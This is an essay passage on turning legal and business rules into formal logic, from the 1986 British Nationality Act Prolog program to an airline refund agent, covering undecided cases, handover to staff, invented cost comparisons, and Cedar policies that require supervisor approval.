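*The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri et al., 1986) provides early evidence of how far formal rules can go. It describes an experiment that translated most of a 1981 statute into the logic behind the programming language Prolog, in which rules have the form "A if B and C". Fariba Sadri, a student, translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages into roughly 500 rules in July and August 1983, without expert legal help. The paper suggests that an airline could use the same techniques for its rules on refunds and reservation changes.

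The group chose the Act partly because it suited the method. It was fairly self-contained, no court decisions had yet complicated it, and most of its conditions concern concrete matters such as dates and places of birth. Vague phrases such as "good character" appear only at the lowest level of detail, and the program gave qualified answers for them, for example that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. The group found less imprecision and ambiguity than it had expected. However, it tried the program on only a limited number of real and invented people, and did not report how often the answers were correct.

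Negation was harder. Under the Act, a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom counts as having been born there to a qualifying parent unless somebody shows the contrary. Prolog, like Datalog, treats whatever it cannot prove as false. If the program has no information about the parents, it cannot prove that either one qualifies, so it concludes that neither does. It then treats this conclusion as the contrary evidence and denies the child citizenship, the opposite of the Act's intended result. The group repaired the rule so that the program had to identify both parents before it could reach that conclusion, and had it ask the user about the parents' citizenship and settlement.

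Other clauses refer to people who would have become citizens if they had not died. The group wrote separate rules for these cases and found the work extremely tedious, mainly because it was hard to work out what the drafters had meant. Ministerial discretion was easier to handle. One clause lets the Secretary of State extend a twelve-month limit to six years in special circumstances, so the group wrote one rule for the normal limit and another that applies only if the Secretary of State has decided to extend it.

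The work also exposed a gap in the Act. An abandoned child can become a citizen because nobody knows who the parents are. If somebody later identifies them and neither qualifies, the logic requires the program to withdraw its conclusion, but the Act makes no provision for this.

Sergot and colleagues showed that logic can express hundreds of connected rules from a real statute closely enough for a computer to run them. Their program asked the user about facts it could not derive and accepted the answers. People therefore still decided the cases in Hart's penumbra, so the result doesn't refute him.

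### Five responses to an undecided request

Suppose the passenger whose plane turned back wants a refund on an uninsured economy ticket that she bought a month ago. The airline's records list the flight as "returned", a status that the schema does not include. The checker therefore has no value for whether she has flown a leg or whether the airline cancelled her flight, and the rules give no answer about her refund.

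The checker must first detect that the rules do not decide the case. A checker that treats missing facts as false, as that of Palumbo and colleagues does, would find no ground for cancelling and no flown leg, so it would apply the default decision, as it does for any customer who has no ground. The code that reads flight statuses should therefore report any unfamiliar value so that the airline's software can handle the request separately.

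The software can then refuse, allow the cancellation, ask the customer, pass the case to a person or let a language model judge. The following figures are invented to compare the costs of these options. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the airline, on reflection, would want to refund her. A wrong refusal costs it 200 dollars in complaints and lost business, and a wrong refund costs 300. An employee decides correctly, at a cost of 12 dollars in working time. A model costs almost nothing to run and is wrong 10% of the time, whichever answer is right. The last column covers a request to waive a 20-dollar seat fee on her next flight, where either mistake costs 20 dollars and the other assumptions stay the same.

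| Response | Expected cost: cancellation | Expected cost: seat fee |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0.8 × 200 = 160 | 0.8 × 20 = 16 |
| Allow | 0.2 × 300 = 60 | 0.2 × 20 = 4 |
| Let a model judge | 0.1 × (160 + 60) = 22 | 0.1 × (16 + 4) = 2 |
| Pass to a person | 12 | 12 |

It costs the airline least to have a person decide the cancellation and a model decide the seat fee. These figures include only the airline's costs, but the customer loses the price of her ticket if a refusal is wrong, and she has to wait if a person decides. However, the airline can reverse a refusal more easily than it can recover a refund. If no employee is available at night, it makes sense to hold the cancellation, tell her that somebody will review it and record the time of her request so that the delay doesn't count against her.

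The table omits asking the customer because her answer may not settle the case. The nationality program could ask for a missing date of birth, but the airline already knows what happened to the plane and has no rule for it. The airline can still ask what she wants. If she would be happy with a seat on tomorrow's flight, and the rules allow that change, nobody has to decide about the refund.

Passing the case to a person works only if that person can make a real decision. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a distinction from economics between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, the ability to do so in practice. An employee who receives only the agent's recommendation and an "approve" button has little real authority. She also needs the conversation, the booking record, the missing facts and the clauses that come closest to covering the case.

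Performance targets can also undermine the handover to staff. The same paper cites research showing that tying pay to an easily measured task can draw effort away from other tasks, as when teachers paid according to test scores concentrate on test preparation. If the airline rewards its developers for reducing transfers to staff, they have a reason to make the agent decide cases it should pass on.

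Unlike the formal checker, a model can consider the purpose of a rule. But a persistent customer can argue with the model, and two passengers from the same flight may get different answers. The airline could limit the model to small sums and reversible actions, and include "pass to a person" among its permitted answers.

### Recording cases and changing the rules

For each undecided request, the airline should store the conversation up to that point, the facts the checker had and lacked, the version of the rules and the reason no rule settled it. It should then add the final decision, who made it and why. The checker does not mark cases like Fuller's truck as undecided, so customers and staff should also be able to request a review of an ordinary refusal. The airline can store those reviews in the same form.

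An employee's decision in one case should not automatically become a rule for everyone. Hart's chapter describes legislatures that set a general standard, such as a "fair rate", and let a specialist body write the detailed rules, sometimes after an inquiry where people argue for and against them. An airline can divide the work similarly. Supervisors decide individual requests, the policy's owner decides which of those decisions should become rules, and an engineer writes the formal version for someone else to review. A language model may suggest a rule but should have no tool for adopting it. Palumbo and colleagues' guarantee does not cover any policy that lets an agent take actions that can change that policy.

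The airline also has to decide how long to wait before writing a new rule. After one unusual case, it knows little about which features matter, so an early rule may fit the next case badly. But a plane that turns back with 180 passengers can produce 180 similar requests in an afternoon. Deciding them individually, at 12 dollars each, would cost 2,160 dollars, and the decisions might be inconsistent. The policy owner should make one decision for the whole flight that day, with an expiry date, and consider a permanent rule later.

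Each new rule should come with the case that prompted it as a test, plus a similar case with the opposite answer. The airline then re-runs all its earlier tests. It can also run the solver's version check in both directions to confirm that the change affects no other flights. With `returned` true for a flight that turned back, neither of these queries should have a solution:

```
new AND NOT old AND NOT returned
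old AND NOT new AND NOT returned
```

The solver does not examine the code that reads the flight status, so the airline should also replay its labelled conversations and look at every verdict that changed.

### Keeping exceptions under control

The quickest repair is to add "unless the flight returned" to rule 3 and another ground to rule 2. After a few years of such repairs, the combined effect of the rules is hard to predict, since even ten independent true-or-false exceptions can combine in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways.

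Correcting the definition of a fact is often better. The airline could count a leg as flown only if the plane landed somewhere other than its departure airport, and extend `airline_cancelled` to flights that returned without completing the trip. Rules 2 and 3 would then allow the refund with their wording unchanged. A broader definition can change the verdict of every rule that uses the fact, so it needs the same tests as a new rule.

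Such corrections can take a lot of work if the original vocabulary was a poor fit. Sergot and colleagues first treated being somebody's parent as a permanent fact. They then reached a section under which a child born outside marriage becomes legitimate if the parents marry later, which affects whether the Act recognises the father. They had to add a date to the relationship and revise every rule that mentioned a parent. Once the program had hundreds of rules, they found that how easy a change was depended largely on luck, usually on whether they had happened to choose a convenient predicate at the start.

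Some exceptions are too varied for any definition. For these, the airline can copy the program's treatment of ministerial discretion and write a rule that depends on a person's decision. In Cedar, this takes a new permission and a revised version of rule 3:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"cancel", resource)
when { context has supervisorApproved &&
       context.supervisorApproved };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"cancel", resource)
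unless {
  (resource has legsFlown && resource.legsFlown == 0) ||
  (context has supervisorApproved &&
   context.supervisorApproved)
};
```

The first rule permits a cancellation if a supervisor has approved it, even when none of the usual grounds applies. The second still forbids cancelling a flown booking without a supervisor's approval. The approval must come from the staff system, not from the agent, and apply only to this booking. Identity checks and the customer's confirmation are still required.

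The airline can review these approvals every few months. If most concern the same situation, such as cancelled return flights, it can write a rule for that situation and save its supervisors the work. If they have little in common, the decision should stay with the supervisors.
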